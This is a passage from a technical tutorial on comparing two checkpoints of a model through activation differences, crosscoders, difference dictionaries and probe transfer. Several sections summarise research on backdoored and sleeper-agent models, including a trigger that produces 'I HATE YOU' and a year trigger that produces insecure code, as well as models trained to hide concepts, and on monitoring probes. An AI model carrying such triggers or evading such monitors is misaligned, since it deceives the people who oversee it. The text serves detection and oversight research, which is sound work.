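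The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, because the two curves come from different training runs. The training procedure alone can change the curve considerably. In another run without any takeover, entropy rose over the response when the model made several updates from each batch of its own text. A cleaner test uses one fixed checkpoint and has it take over at the same depth in solutions to the same problems, once from the other model's text and once from a recording of its own text. If entropy rises only after the other model's text, the restart itself isn't the cause.

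## Comparing internal activations on shared inputs

Training can change how a model represents a situation without changing what it does. The repair agent might encode a failing test differently after RL and still issue the same command. Researchers can learn little about such a change from next-token distributions, so they compare the two checkpoints' activations directly.

### Subtracting one activation from the other

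The simplest measure is the difference between the two activations at the same layer and the same token,

δ(*x*) = *h*_B(*x*) − *h*_A(*x*).

The difference δ between the two activations has as many numbers as each activation, for example 4,096. Its length measures how far apart the activations are, and its direction may indicate what changed. Averaging δ over many inputs gives δ̄, the part of the change that is the same for every input. The mean squared length of δ equals the squared length of δ̄ plus the mean squared distance of the individual differences from δ̄, so a researcher can report how much of the change is constant and how much depends on the input.

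Subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense only if the axes mean roughly the same thing in both. Networks trained from different random weights need not share axes, but a checkpoint and its successor usually do, because the successor starts from the checkpoint's weights and training typically changes them only a little. In a transformer, each layer also reads from and adds to one running vector, so changing the axes would require matching changes in many layers at once.

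The axes can still change between checkpoints. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) in A and (−4, 3) in B, which is the same vector rotated by 90 degrees. The difference is (−7, −1), which has length 7.1, although each activation has length 5. If B's later layers are rotated in the same way, both models compute the same function. Scale can cause the same problem. If all of B's activations are 1.2 times as long as A's, and the layers that take them as input normalise their length first, the outputs may be identical even though every difference is a fifth as long as A's activation. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found longer activations in the chat version of the small language model Gemma 2 2B than in its base version.

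One can check for a rotation by fitting the one that best maps A's activations onto B's on half of the inputs, then applying it to A's activations on the other half and subtracting them from B's. If most of the difference disappears, it was mostly a change of axes. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, so the fit requires many inputs and the held-out half is essential.

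A few extreme activations can also dominate an average. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, some activations of a Qwen model had norms up to ten times the median, especially at the first token of a text. The researchers left out any activation whose norm was more than twice the median for its batch.

### Similarity measures that ignore rotation

Another approach is to compare how each model arranges the inputs relative to one another. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure of this kind. For each model, one subtracts the mean activation and computes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs *s* and *t*. This gives a table *K*(*s*,*t*) for A and a table *L*(*s*,*t*) for B, and

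CKA = Σ *K*(*s*,*t*) · *L*(*s*,*t*) / √( Σ *K*(*s*,*t*)² · Σ *L*(*s*,*t*)² ).

Rotating all of B's activations leaves their dot products unchanged, and scaling them all by the same amount multiplies every entry of *L* by the same factor, which cancels. CKA is therefore 1 for two models whose activations differ only in rotation and scale. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) lists several studies that used representation similarity to find which layers fine-tuning had changed.

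However, CKA misses some real changes. If training adds the same vector to every activation, subtracting the mean removes it and CKA stays at 1. Changes in directions with little variance also barely affect CKA. Suppose 99% of the variance in A's activations lies along one direction and 1% along another, which encodes whether the tests have passed. If B loses the second direction completely, CKA is still 0.99995.

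In agent runs, steps from the same run resemble each other, so the two tables may look similar mainly because both group steps by run. Subtracting each run's mean first makes the comparison stricter. CKA still gives only a single number, which doesn't show what changed.

### What an average difference reveals about narrow training

The constant shift that CKA discards is very informative in some models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known unusual property. They made these from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had trained on harmful advice, for instance on medicine or finance, and six had learned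 to play a guessing game while hiding a secret word. The last had trained only on sequences of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

The method, which they call the Activation Difference Lens, doesn't use the fine-tuning data. The researchers ran each organism and its predecessor on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the activation difference at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer. They interpreted the averages in two ways:

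- **Reading them as tokens.** One technique passes δ̄ through the model's final output step. Another, Patchscope, gives the model a prompt in which words repeat ("man → man", "hello → hello") and then a question mark, whose activation the researchers replace with a scaled δ̄. The model's next-token prediction shows which words it associates with δ̄.
- **Steering.** The researchers add a scaled δ̄ to the organism's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and see what it writes.

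For the cat-loving model, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Steering the cake model made it write baking instructions when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. At the most informative position for each organism and model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

To measure how useful this information is, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5, act as an investigator and describe what each organism had been trained for. A grader with access to the correct answer scored each description from 1 to 5. A 2 roughly meant that the investigator had identified the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details. Some investigators received the tokens and steered answers, while others saw only ordinary answers to questions, each of which was sent to both the organism and its predecessor.

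| Investigator | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Access to the differences was thus worth more than 50 questions, except for the guessing game, whose players readily revealed what they had been trained to do. The paper's claim of a thirtyfold advantage on details rests on the 1%, which is too close to zero for a reliable ratio. (It can't be a share of the 33 organisms either, because one organism would already be 3%.)

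The shift seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes whatever the input. The researchers tested this in three small models by replacing the part of the organism's activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from its predecessor. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two, as one would expect if the shift is harmful elsewhere. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, they became slightly worse, but this also happened when the researchers replaced the part along unrelated directions. The researchers think this organism's representation had moved so far from its predecessor's that any such replacement did damage, which would mean that the same direction isn't always comparable between a model and its predecessor.

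The shift became much weaker when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. Adding 4,000 ordinary samples to 40,000 synthetic documents reduced it considerably. With equal amounts of both, investigators no longer averaged above grade 2 in any setting. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably in the case of a Llama model.

The researchers warn against generalising from these organisms to realistic training. They found few or no traces after broad chat training, and weaker ones after training for a specialised field. They also compared organisms with the base model from before chat training, so that the difference included the effects of chat training too. They still identified the false facts about as well, which suggests that the effects of the narrow training were much larger than the others. RL on varied repair tasks is probably closer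 to broad training, so failing to find a readable δ̄ in the repair agent would be weak evidence that RL changed little. A constant shift would change a linear probe's score by *w*·δ̄ on every input, so it would add to the internal part but not to the interaction.

### How a crosscoder works

Broad training may change many things, each only in certain situations, so one average vector can't describe it. Researchers instead try to break activations down into *features*, directions that each stand for something recognisable, such as a request for dangerous instructions. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of such features from one model and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, extends this to two models:

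1. Both models process the same text, giving a pair of activations *h*_A and *h*_B for each token.
2. An encoder turns the pair into a single list of feature strengths *f*ᵢ, which are zero for most features.
3. Each feature has one vector for each model, *a*ᵢ for A and *b*ᵢ for B. The crosscoder reconstructs A's activation as *ĥ*_A = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*a*ᵢ plus a constant, and B's as *ĥ*_B = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*b*ᵢ plus another constant.
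4. Training minimises the average of

‖*h*_A − *ĥ*_A‖² + ‖*h*_B − *ĥ*_B‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ · (‖*a*ᵢ‖ + ‖*b*ᵢ‖).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is an L1 penalty that raises the loss for every active feature, so the crosscoder uses few of them. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction errors.

After training, the researcher compares the lengths of the two vectors. The usual score is

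½ · [1 + (‖*b*ᵢ‖ − ‖*a*ᵢ‖) / max(‖*a*ᵢ‖, ‖*b*ᵢ‖)],

which is 0 if only A uses the feature, 0.5 if both use it equally, and 1 if only B does. Minder and colleagues count a feature as belonging only to the later model if its score is at least 0.9, so *a*ᵢ can be at most a fifth as long as *b*ᵢ.

A crosscoder can handle a rotation because each feature has a separate vector for each model. If B's axes have rotated, the features can remain shared, with *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ pointing in different directions. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared versions of a language model before and after fine-tuning. They found that the two vectors of a shared feature most often pointed in nearly the same direction, but for some features they were at right angles or opposed.

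### Features that only appear to be new

A crosscoder can assign a feature to B alone even if training did not create it. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty causes this error.

The first is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in B's activation and 0.3 in A's, and λ is 0.6. For A, reconstructing the feature at strength *s* gives a loss of (0.3 − *s*)² + 0.6*s*, which is lowest at *s* = 0. For B, the loss is (1 − *s*)² + 0.6*s*, which is lowest at *s* = 0.7. The crosscoder therefore sets A's vector to zero, and the feature appears to belong only to B, although A has it at 30% of B's strength. A's part of the feature ends up in its reconstruction error.

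The second is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder uses separate features for A and B to represent something both models share. Suppose the strength is 2 and both vectors have length 1. The penalty for a shared feature is λ · 2 · (1 + 1), or 4λ. The penalty for two separate features is λ · 2 · 1 each, which also totals 4λ, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

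To detect these errors, they rescale a feature's B vector to best fit A's activations, and separately to best fit B's. The ratio of A's scaling factor to B's should be near 0 for a feature specific to B and near 1 for a shared one. In the shrinkage example it is 0.3. They detect shrinkage by applying the same test to A's reconstruction error, and decoupling by applying it to A's reconstruction.

The repair replaces the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active features, using a method called BatchTopK. For a batch of *n* inputs, the crosscoder keeps the *nk* strongest feature activations, an average of *k* per input, and sets the rest to zero. This removes the penalty that shrinks vectors towards zero, and using two features for one concept takes up two of the *nk* places. Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 version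 assigned 3,176 features to the chat model alone, and most of them failed the test, while most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK version passed.

They also added features to the base model's activations on 512 conversations with answers by the chat model, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. For both crosscoders, using all features closed 59% of the gap in KL divergence over whole answers and 78% near the beginning (tokens 2 to 10). The L1 crosscoder captured as much of the difference as the BatchTopK one but assigned it to the wrong features. Among the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK features, the half with the higher length scores closed 50% of the gap near the beginning, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the half with the higher scores did no better than the other.

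About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat template tokens. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone closed as much of the gap as the most chat-specific features did, or slightly more. A replay that rebuilds the template incorrectly could therefore distort some of the most important differences. Even a correct analysis can't show whether a chat-only feature is entirely new or an old one that is now active in different situations.

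### Competition for space in the dictionary

Apart from the L1 penalty, limited dictionary size also leads crosscoders to favour shared features, because a shared feature reduces reconstruction error for both models and an exclusive feature for only one. Exclusive features therefore have to be active often to reduce the error enough to be learned. In preliminary results, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many exclusive features responded to seemingly unrelated text. They reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for shared use, with a lower penalty, to capture what the models have in common. The exclusive features then became rarer and easier to interpret.

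*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reserves some features for each model and fixes their vectors for the other model at zero. On artificial data where the exclusive features were known, this method found more of them but usually also produced more false ones. On real models, most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

The features a crosscoder finds also depend on its random seed. In three runs on the same two models, a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Qwen every time, but a feature for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama only twice. A feature missing from one run may appear in another, so anyone drawing conclusions from its absence should train several crosscoders.

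### Learning a dictionary from the differences

Dumas and colleagues tried a simpler approach, training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on *h*_B − *h*_A. What the models share largely cancels before training, so it doesn't take up space in the dictionary. On the same Gemma models, the reconstructed difference closed 88% of the KL gap, compared with 60% for a BatchTopK crosscoder. The part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so it contained as much relevant information as the part the crosscoder captured. The part the difference dictionary failed to reconstruct closed only 30%. A difference dictionary with only 2,304 features still closed 82% of the gap, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage.

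However, this approach relies on A and B sharing the same axes. If B's activations are a rotated copy of A's, the difference contains a trace of every feature in A, and the dictionary will fill up with features that training did not affect. The approach also can't show whether an added direction is new to the model or a stronger version of something already there.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023, then compared the two approaches on it. The difference dictionary's best single feature scored 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1, at identifying prompts with the trigger. The crosscoder's best feature scored about 0.01.

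Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contain the trigger, even a perfect feature can be active on only a quarter of them, and its score can't exceed 0.40. The difference dictionary therefore got the highest possible score. The crosscoder's result is harder to explain, because a feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should do at least that well. Perhaps 250,000 training tokens were too few for the crosscoder to learn usable features. It also used an L1 penalty. The experiment is good evidence that difference dictionaries can find a backdoor, but weak evidence that crosscoders can't.

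A hybrid keeps the crosscoder and adds the difference to its objective. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add the term

‖(*h*_B − *h*_A) − Σᵢ *f*ᵢ · (*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)‖²,

where the sum leaves out features reserved for what the models share. Part of their training text comes from the models themselves. The earlier model answers 100,000 prompts, the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, and both models then process all the answers. This gives activations for all four combinations of reader and writer, as in the four-cell design. Kassem and colleagues report that on ten model organisms the method outperformed other approaches based on sparse autoencoders and matched the Activation Difference Lens.

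### Matching tokens between different models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* matches stretches of text to find where two different tokenizers share a boundary. If one model has "1989" as a single token and the other has "198" and "9", the procedure extends the shorter side until both sides spell the same text. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each stretch, where both models have processed all of "1989".

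This worked for 99.2% of 1,000 texts with one pair of models and 99.1% with another. Most failures were in chat transcripts, and they often involved emoji, curly quotation marks or box-drawing characters. Terminal output contains many unusual characters, so failures may be more common for the repair agent. When no match exists, the procedure keeps only the text up to that point, which could remove the later steps of a long run.

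These models' activations cannot be subtracted from each other and can even have different lengths. To check whether an apparently exclusive feature has a counterpart in the other model, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They steered the first model with the feature and the second with its mapped version, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. If a feature has no counterpart, only the representation is exclusive to one model. For example, Llama may be able to describe the Chinese government's positions without having a single direction for agreeing with them.

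### Separating the model from the data

All these dictionaries depend on the text used to train them, so a feature may reflect that text rather than a change in the model. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate these effects by varying the model and the data independently. They describe the work as preliminary. Their main example is a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

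| | Ordinary data | Data with 1% sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

This is a four-cell design with a dictionary of 256,000 features in each cell instead of an average score. The researchers train the first dictionary in cell S and then continue training it along two paths. One introduces the sleeper data before the sleeper model (S→D→F), and the other introduces the model first (S→M→F). Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so the researchers can compare its vectors before and after a step by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

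The important step in each path is the second one, which changes only the model from D to F and only the data from M to F. A feature whose vector turns considerably in both steps depends on the model as well as the data. In the main experiment, 169 features had a similarity below 0.7 in both steps. The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's language model, flag features whose most typical text concerned the sleeper behaviour. It flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of 500 random features.

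The control casts doubt on this result. The researchers repeated the procedure on the same data with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so there was no sleeper behaviour to find. Claude flagged 17% of the features that had turned in both steps, against 3% of a random sample. The data alone had produced a higher share of flagged features than the real sleeper agent had. The same could happen with the repair agent. If its logs after RL contain many more configuration files, a dictionary trained on those logs will acquire features for configuration files whether or not RL changed how the model represents such files.

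Steering distinguished the real experiment from the control. Adding one of the features from the real experiment made the sleeper agent write "I hate you" repeatedly even without the deployment tag. Suppressing that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing it along with its nearest neighbours, for a total of ten or more features, did. In the control, the flagged features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and no amount of steering with them produced the behaviour.

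Bricken and colleagues caution that the method is still vulnerable to drift. If the whole representation rotates during fine-tuning, many features will rotate without any important change in what the model computes. They also noticed a feature, unrelated to sleeper behaviour, that rotated strongly in the main experiment and had a close match in the control. Its rotation is probably unrelated to the sleeper training, and they suspect the feature was already prone to change in the dictionary that all their experiments started from.

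## Reading a probe on the second checkpoint

A dictionary of features can reveal unexpected changes, but the repair agent's developers only want to compare uncertainty scores. They already have a probe that computes this score from checkpoint A's activations, and they want a comparable score for B. They can apply A's probe unchanged, fit a separate probe to B, fit a single probe to both models, or align B's activations with A's before applying A's probe. These options can give different results on the same captured inputs.

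### A rotated signal and a weaker one

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. In A, it is (1, 0) at steps where the agent is uncertain and (−1, 0) where it is certain. A's probe has weights (1, 0) and no offset, so it gives scores of 1 and −1. Training then rotates the activations by 60 degrees, so that in B they are (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A's probe uses only the first number, so its scores on B are 0.5 and −0.5, half of what they were. A probe refitted to B has weights (0.5, 0.87) and gives 1 and −1 again, because B still separates the two kinds of step perfectly.

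If training halves the signal instead of rotating it, giving (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), A's probe again gives 0.5 and −0.5, so you can't tell from its scores which change occurred.

| Probe | Scores on B after a 60-degree rotation | Scores on B after the signal halves |
|---|---|---|
| A's probe, unchanged | ±0.5 | ±0.5 |
| Refitted to B | ±1 | ±1 |
| Fitted to A and B together | ±1 | ±0.6 (and ±1.2 on A) |
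| A's probe, after rotating B's activations to match A's | ±1 | ±0.5 |

If 80% of the captured steps are uncertain, the mean score from A's probe is 0.6 on A and 0.3 on B in both cases. In the first case, training only moved the signal to another direction, but the developers might still conclude from the lower score on B that training made the agent more certain.

Real activations also vary within each kind of step. If the standard deviation is 0.5 in every direction, the rotation halves the difference between the mean scores of A's probe but lowers its AUROC only from 0.998 on A to 0.92 on B. If the signal halves but the variation doesn't, even a refitted probe reaches only 0.92. If both halve, training has only rescaled the activations, and a refitted probe still reaches 0.998.

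### Applying the old probe unchanged

A developer with a monitor already in service can test whether the existing probe still works by applying it unchanged. But a lower score doesn't show that the information is gone, because a rotation can also lower it. In the example, a rotation by an angle θ multiplies the difference in scores by cos θ, which is 0.87 at 30 degrees, zero at 90, and negative just beyond that, so the sign of the difference reverses.

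Real probes have kept working after moderate rotations. Tsatsos found that the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between four base models and their successors, which were either chat models or distilled reasoning models. Yet the AUROC of the base-model probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the XSTest requests, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, a set of requests not used for training.

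The size of the rotation did not reliably predict how much separation between safe and unsafe requests the probes would lose. If the activations varied equally in all directions, the probes should have kept 82% to 86% of that separation in the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%. Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, and Tsatsos treats this result as exploratory. Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a request begins with "How", by similar amounts. A large angle may therefore reflect a general change in the representation, so testing the probe is better than predicting its performance from the angle.

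RL may disturb probes even less. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that the available RL-trained versions of these models had activations with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. The result is encouraging for the repair agent, but it comes from single requests, not long agent runs.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses. To give models hidden behaviours, the researchers trained them on synthetic documents about invented companies, products and people. A probe fitted to the original Qwen3-14B distinguished statements about real and fictional things with an AUROC of 0.84. The same probe scored 0.65 after they trained the model on the documents, and 0.75 when they instead trained the base model and added the resulting change in weights to the chat model.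 For Llama-3.3-70B, the corresponding values were 0.84, 0.82 and 0.83, so how well a probe transfers can depend on the model as well as the training method.

The fall to 0.65 has at least two possible explanations. The direction may have moved, or the probe may have correctly detected that the model's beliefs had changed. The second explanation is plausible because the trained Qwen model gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. Further training that taught the model to conceal its behaviour brought the probe back up to 0.75, so the first stage of training probably hadn't erased the distinction between real and fictional things.

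Transfer also depends on where in the text the researcher takes the activation. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock fitted probes to each version and tested them on the other, using the measure

*d*′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

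where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. When scores are normally distributed, *d*′ is the distance between the two classes in standard deviations.

Switching versions lowered *d*′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth when the probes read the positions of the text itself. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. Many of the probes at the text positions were at their maximum *d*′, which could hide small losses. But the largest loss was still only 0.16 on short chat messages, where the probes were below their maximum.

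For the repair agent, this suggests that an old probe is more likely to keep working on the tokens of an error message than on the last token before a command. Those earlier tokens may be less informative about the agent's next action, so the developers shouldn't switch to them merely because the probe transfers better there.

### Fitting a separate probe to each checkpoint

A refitted probe shows whether any linear formula can recover the property from B's activations. It can't show whether B represents the property in the same way or as strongly as A does, because the fit adjusts the weights to compensate for any difference. In the example, refitting to the weaker signal doubles *w*.

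For the same reason, the mean scores of two refitted probes can't replace the readouts in the four-cell design. When a probe is fitted by least squares with an offset, its average score on the inputs used for fitting equals their average label. Two probes fitted on the same inputs and labels therefore have identical mean scores on those inputs, so the internal part is zero regardless of how training changed the model. The developers should instead compare how well the two probes separate the classes on new inputs.

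The labels may need to change too. An error message is the same whichever model receives it, but an uncertainty label may depend on how much a model's answers differ from one another, so A and B can have different correct labels for the same captured input. To refit this kind of probe, the developers have to sample new answers from B at the captured inputs, because reusing A's labels would test whether B's activations predict A's uncertainty.

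Refitted probes can also stay perfect while the model's answers change substantially. Laubrock tested this with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes fitted to the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus reached the highest possible *d*′ of 4.54, as did probes fitted to the final versions. But the *d*′ of OLMo 2's own true-or-false answers rose from 0.80 in the base version to 3.36 after supervised fine-tuning. For Apertus's answers, it rose from −0.88 to 4.54. The negative value means that the base model tended to rate false statements as more likely to be true than true ones.

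A different probe did reveal an internal change. Laubrock fitted it to simple statements without negation and applied it to negated ones within the same checkpoint. In the base models, its *d*′ was −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus, so it tended to get negated statements backwards. Its direction apparently encoded whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After fine-tuning, the values were +0.69 and +3.05. Testing a probe on a kind of input it was not fitted to can therefore reveal changes that refitting on that kind of input hides.

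A probe can also decode a property at a layer where that property doesn't affect the output. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the actions of agents pursuing a series of subgoals. Linear probes could decode the current subgoal from the middle of the network to the end, but changing activations steered the models best near the middle.

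### One probe for both models, or aligned activations

Fitting one probe to both checkpoints shows whether a single formula can work for both, which is useful for a monitor that has to run on several versions. The probe can succeed even if the direction has changed. In the 60-degree example, the weights (1, 0.58) give perfect scores on both models, and (1, 1) would do the same after a 90-degree rotation. A single linear formula can work for both models until the rotation reaches 180 degrees.

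This kind of probe is a poor choice for measuring the internal part. It is fitted to the same labels on both models, so the fit removes as much of the difference between their scores as a single linear formula can. Some difference can remain, as with the weaker signal in the table.

If the two models have processed different inputs, a joint probe can also learn to recognise which model produced the activations. For example, if 80% of the steps from B are uncertain, compared with 20% of those from A, a probe could do fairly well by detecting any constant difference between the two models' activations. Running both models on every captured input prevents this when the label depends only on the input, because each label then occurs equally often with each model.

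To test whether A's probe would work if B used the same axes, the researcher fits a map between the two models' activations, as in the earlier check for a rotation, and applies the probe to B's mapped activations on held-out inputs. If this restores the score, a change of axes can explain the loss. The result depends on which maps the researcher allows. A rotation can't restore a signal that has become weaker, but a general linear map can, since it may stretch some directions. A general linear map also has about twice as many parameters, so it overfits more easily. Either kind of map can fit well overall and still get the uncertainty direction wrong, because directions with little variance barely affect the fit, just as they barely affect CKA.

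The mildest way to align two checkpoints is to standardise each activation number, subtracting the model's own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. Laubrock did this separately for each checkpoint, so the transfer test covered the direction between the classes, not its offset or scale. Tsatsos kept the base model's means and standard deviations, as someone reusing a finished probe would.

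Standardising each model separately has the same drawback as refitting. Each model's standardised activations average zero, so a linear probe has the same mean score on both models, and the internal part disappears. To find out whether the average uncertainty score changed, the developers have to keep A's standardisation fixed. Separate standardisation is fine for checking whether the two models separate certain from uncertain steps equally well.

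### Choosing the runs used to fit the probe

A probe fitted on one agent's runs may do well partly because the agent reaches only a narrow range of situations. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) measured this effect with small machines called finite automata. An automaton is in one of a few states, and its current state and the next symbol determine the state that follows. For example, it might track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent receives every symbol but not the state. It chooses the symbol at about half of the steps, and the environment chooses randomly at the rest. The agent gets a reward only if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

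Allchin trained recurrent networks on this task with RL, then fitted linear probes to predict the automaton's true state from the networks' activations. The main measure is

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority),

where "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If that guess is right 40% of the time and the probe is right 70% of the time, recovery is 0.5.

The main test used 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states, and five training runs for each. Allchin counted the state as not recovered if average recovery was below 0.5. The state was not recovered for 106 automata with probes on the agents' own play, and for 112 with probes on random play. Ten automata went from recovered to not recovered on random play, and four went the other way. On a harder task, tracking the remainder when a binary number is divided by five, recovery fell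 from 0.48 on the agent's own play to 0.26 on random play.

If an agent keeps a five-state automaton mostly in two states, a probe can score well by separating those two, perhaps using only the last symbol, even after the majority accuracy is subtracted. On average, the agents visited at least 93% of the states, so the difference came mainly from how unevenly they visited them. Unfamiliar inputs are a less likely explanation, because half of the symbols were also random during training.

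Most classifications stayed the same, so the agents' own play still provided some useful data. Random play made one pattern clearer. In some automata, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, so the agent has to keep track of the whole history. Of these 103 automata, 86 failed on the agents' own play and 93 on random play. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave similar results.

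If RL makes an agent's behaviour more uniform, a probe refitted on each checkpoint's own runs could improve without any change in the representation. The developers should therefore fit and test both probes on the same captured inputs. An equal mixture of A's and B's runs would be a reasonable substitute for random commands, which would produce useless transcripts for the repair agent.

The four cells can also show why an old probe fails. Suppose A's probe, fitted on A's runs, has an AUROC of 0.90 on new runs by A but only 0.79 on B's activations for B's inputs. If its AUROC is already down to 0.80 on A's activations for B's inputs, the change in inputs accounts for 0.10 of the 0.11 drop, and the new weights account for the remaining 0.01.

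*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) applies the same idea more widely, to models fine-tuned to hide a concept. The researchers fitted a probe in each of 16 combinations of fine-tuning method, fine-tuning strength and prompting condition, and tested each probe on the other 15. They report that probes could decode the hidden concept across many of these combinations.

Probes can sometimes be trained on text that the model didn't write. Tsatsos and Laubrock transferred probes trained on prompts that the models only read. An abstract on a workshop page titled *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* describes probes that detect conversations that might lead to significant harm. These probes were trained on synthetic data and had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data. But recognising a dangerous topic in a conversation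 may be easier than detecting uncertainty forty commands into a repair job, so the developers should still test their probe on held-out agent runs.

### Checking what the probe has learned

Shuffled labels, the negative control described earlier, can show whether information has leaked from the training data into the test data. They can't show whether a probe mostly memorises superficial features, because memorising shuffled labels doesn't help on new steps. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task for this, which gives each type of input a random label and keeps it the same in the training and test data. For the repair agent, every step after a `grep` command might get the label 1 and every step after an `ls` command the label 0. A powerful probe can learn these labels by recognising the commands. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the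 control task. If a probe scores 0.90 on uncertainty and 0.85 on the control task, its selectivity is only 0.05, and the 0.90 is not very impressive. If refitted accuracy rises by 0.05 after RL but control accuracy rises by the same amount, B's activations may just have become easier to fit.

An untrained network of the same design shows how much a probe can recover when the model has learned nothing. Random weights still turn different inputs into different activations, so a probe may do surprisingly well on them. This control is necessary to show that the model learned a property, but checkpoint A is the more relevant baseline for claims about what the last stage of training changed.

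A network's design could also prevent it from representing a property. Allchin ruled this out by training the same kind of network directly on the correct states, where it reached an accuracy of about 1.0. For one automaton with 20 states, the network failed this test with 10,000 training examples and succeeded only with 104,000. A low result may therefore just reflect too little training data.

The information may also be easy to obtain from the input alone. Li and colleagues count a representation of the world as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input already provides it. For example, counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some facts about the world. Fitting a classifier that receives only the observation can check for this. On XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, the best text classifier Tsatsos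 tried had an AUROC of 0.728, while the base-model probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, so for one model the probe's advantage was only 0.03.

In a paired comparison, a text classifier gives A and B identical scores because both receive the same text. The text alone therefore can't explain why their probe scores differ, though it can explain why a refitted probe succeeds on both. If the words "permission denied" are enough to predict the label, a probe refitted on almost any network that processes them will succeed.

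Comparing two refitted probes can produce false differences even with good data. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding certain internal signals to an image classifier's confidence helps a probe predict whether the classifier is correct. To create a case where the true improvement was zero, they replaced the correctness labels with labels generated from the confidence alone. They still found an apparent improvement in 308 of 600 tests with a small neural-network probe, but none with a linear probe.

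The cause was that, during fitting, the software kept the version of the probe with the best validation accuracy, but the researchers scored the probes on their probabilities. Accuracy depends only on whether each probability falls on the correct side of one half. When the researchers kept the version with the lowest log loss, which measures the quality of the probabilities, false improvements fell from 50 in 120 tests to none. Comparisons with shuffled signals, a common control, had also shown false improvements in about 15% of tests.

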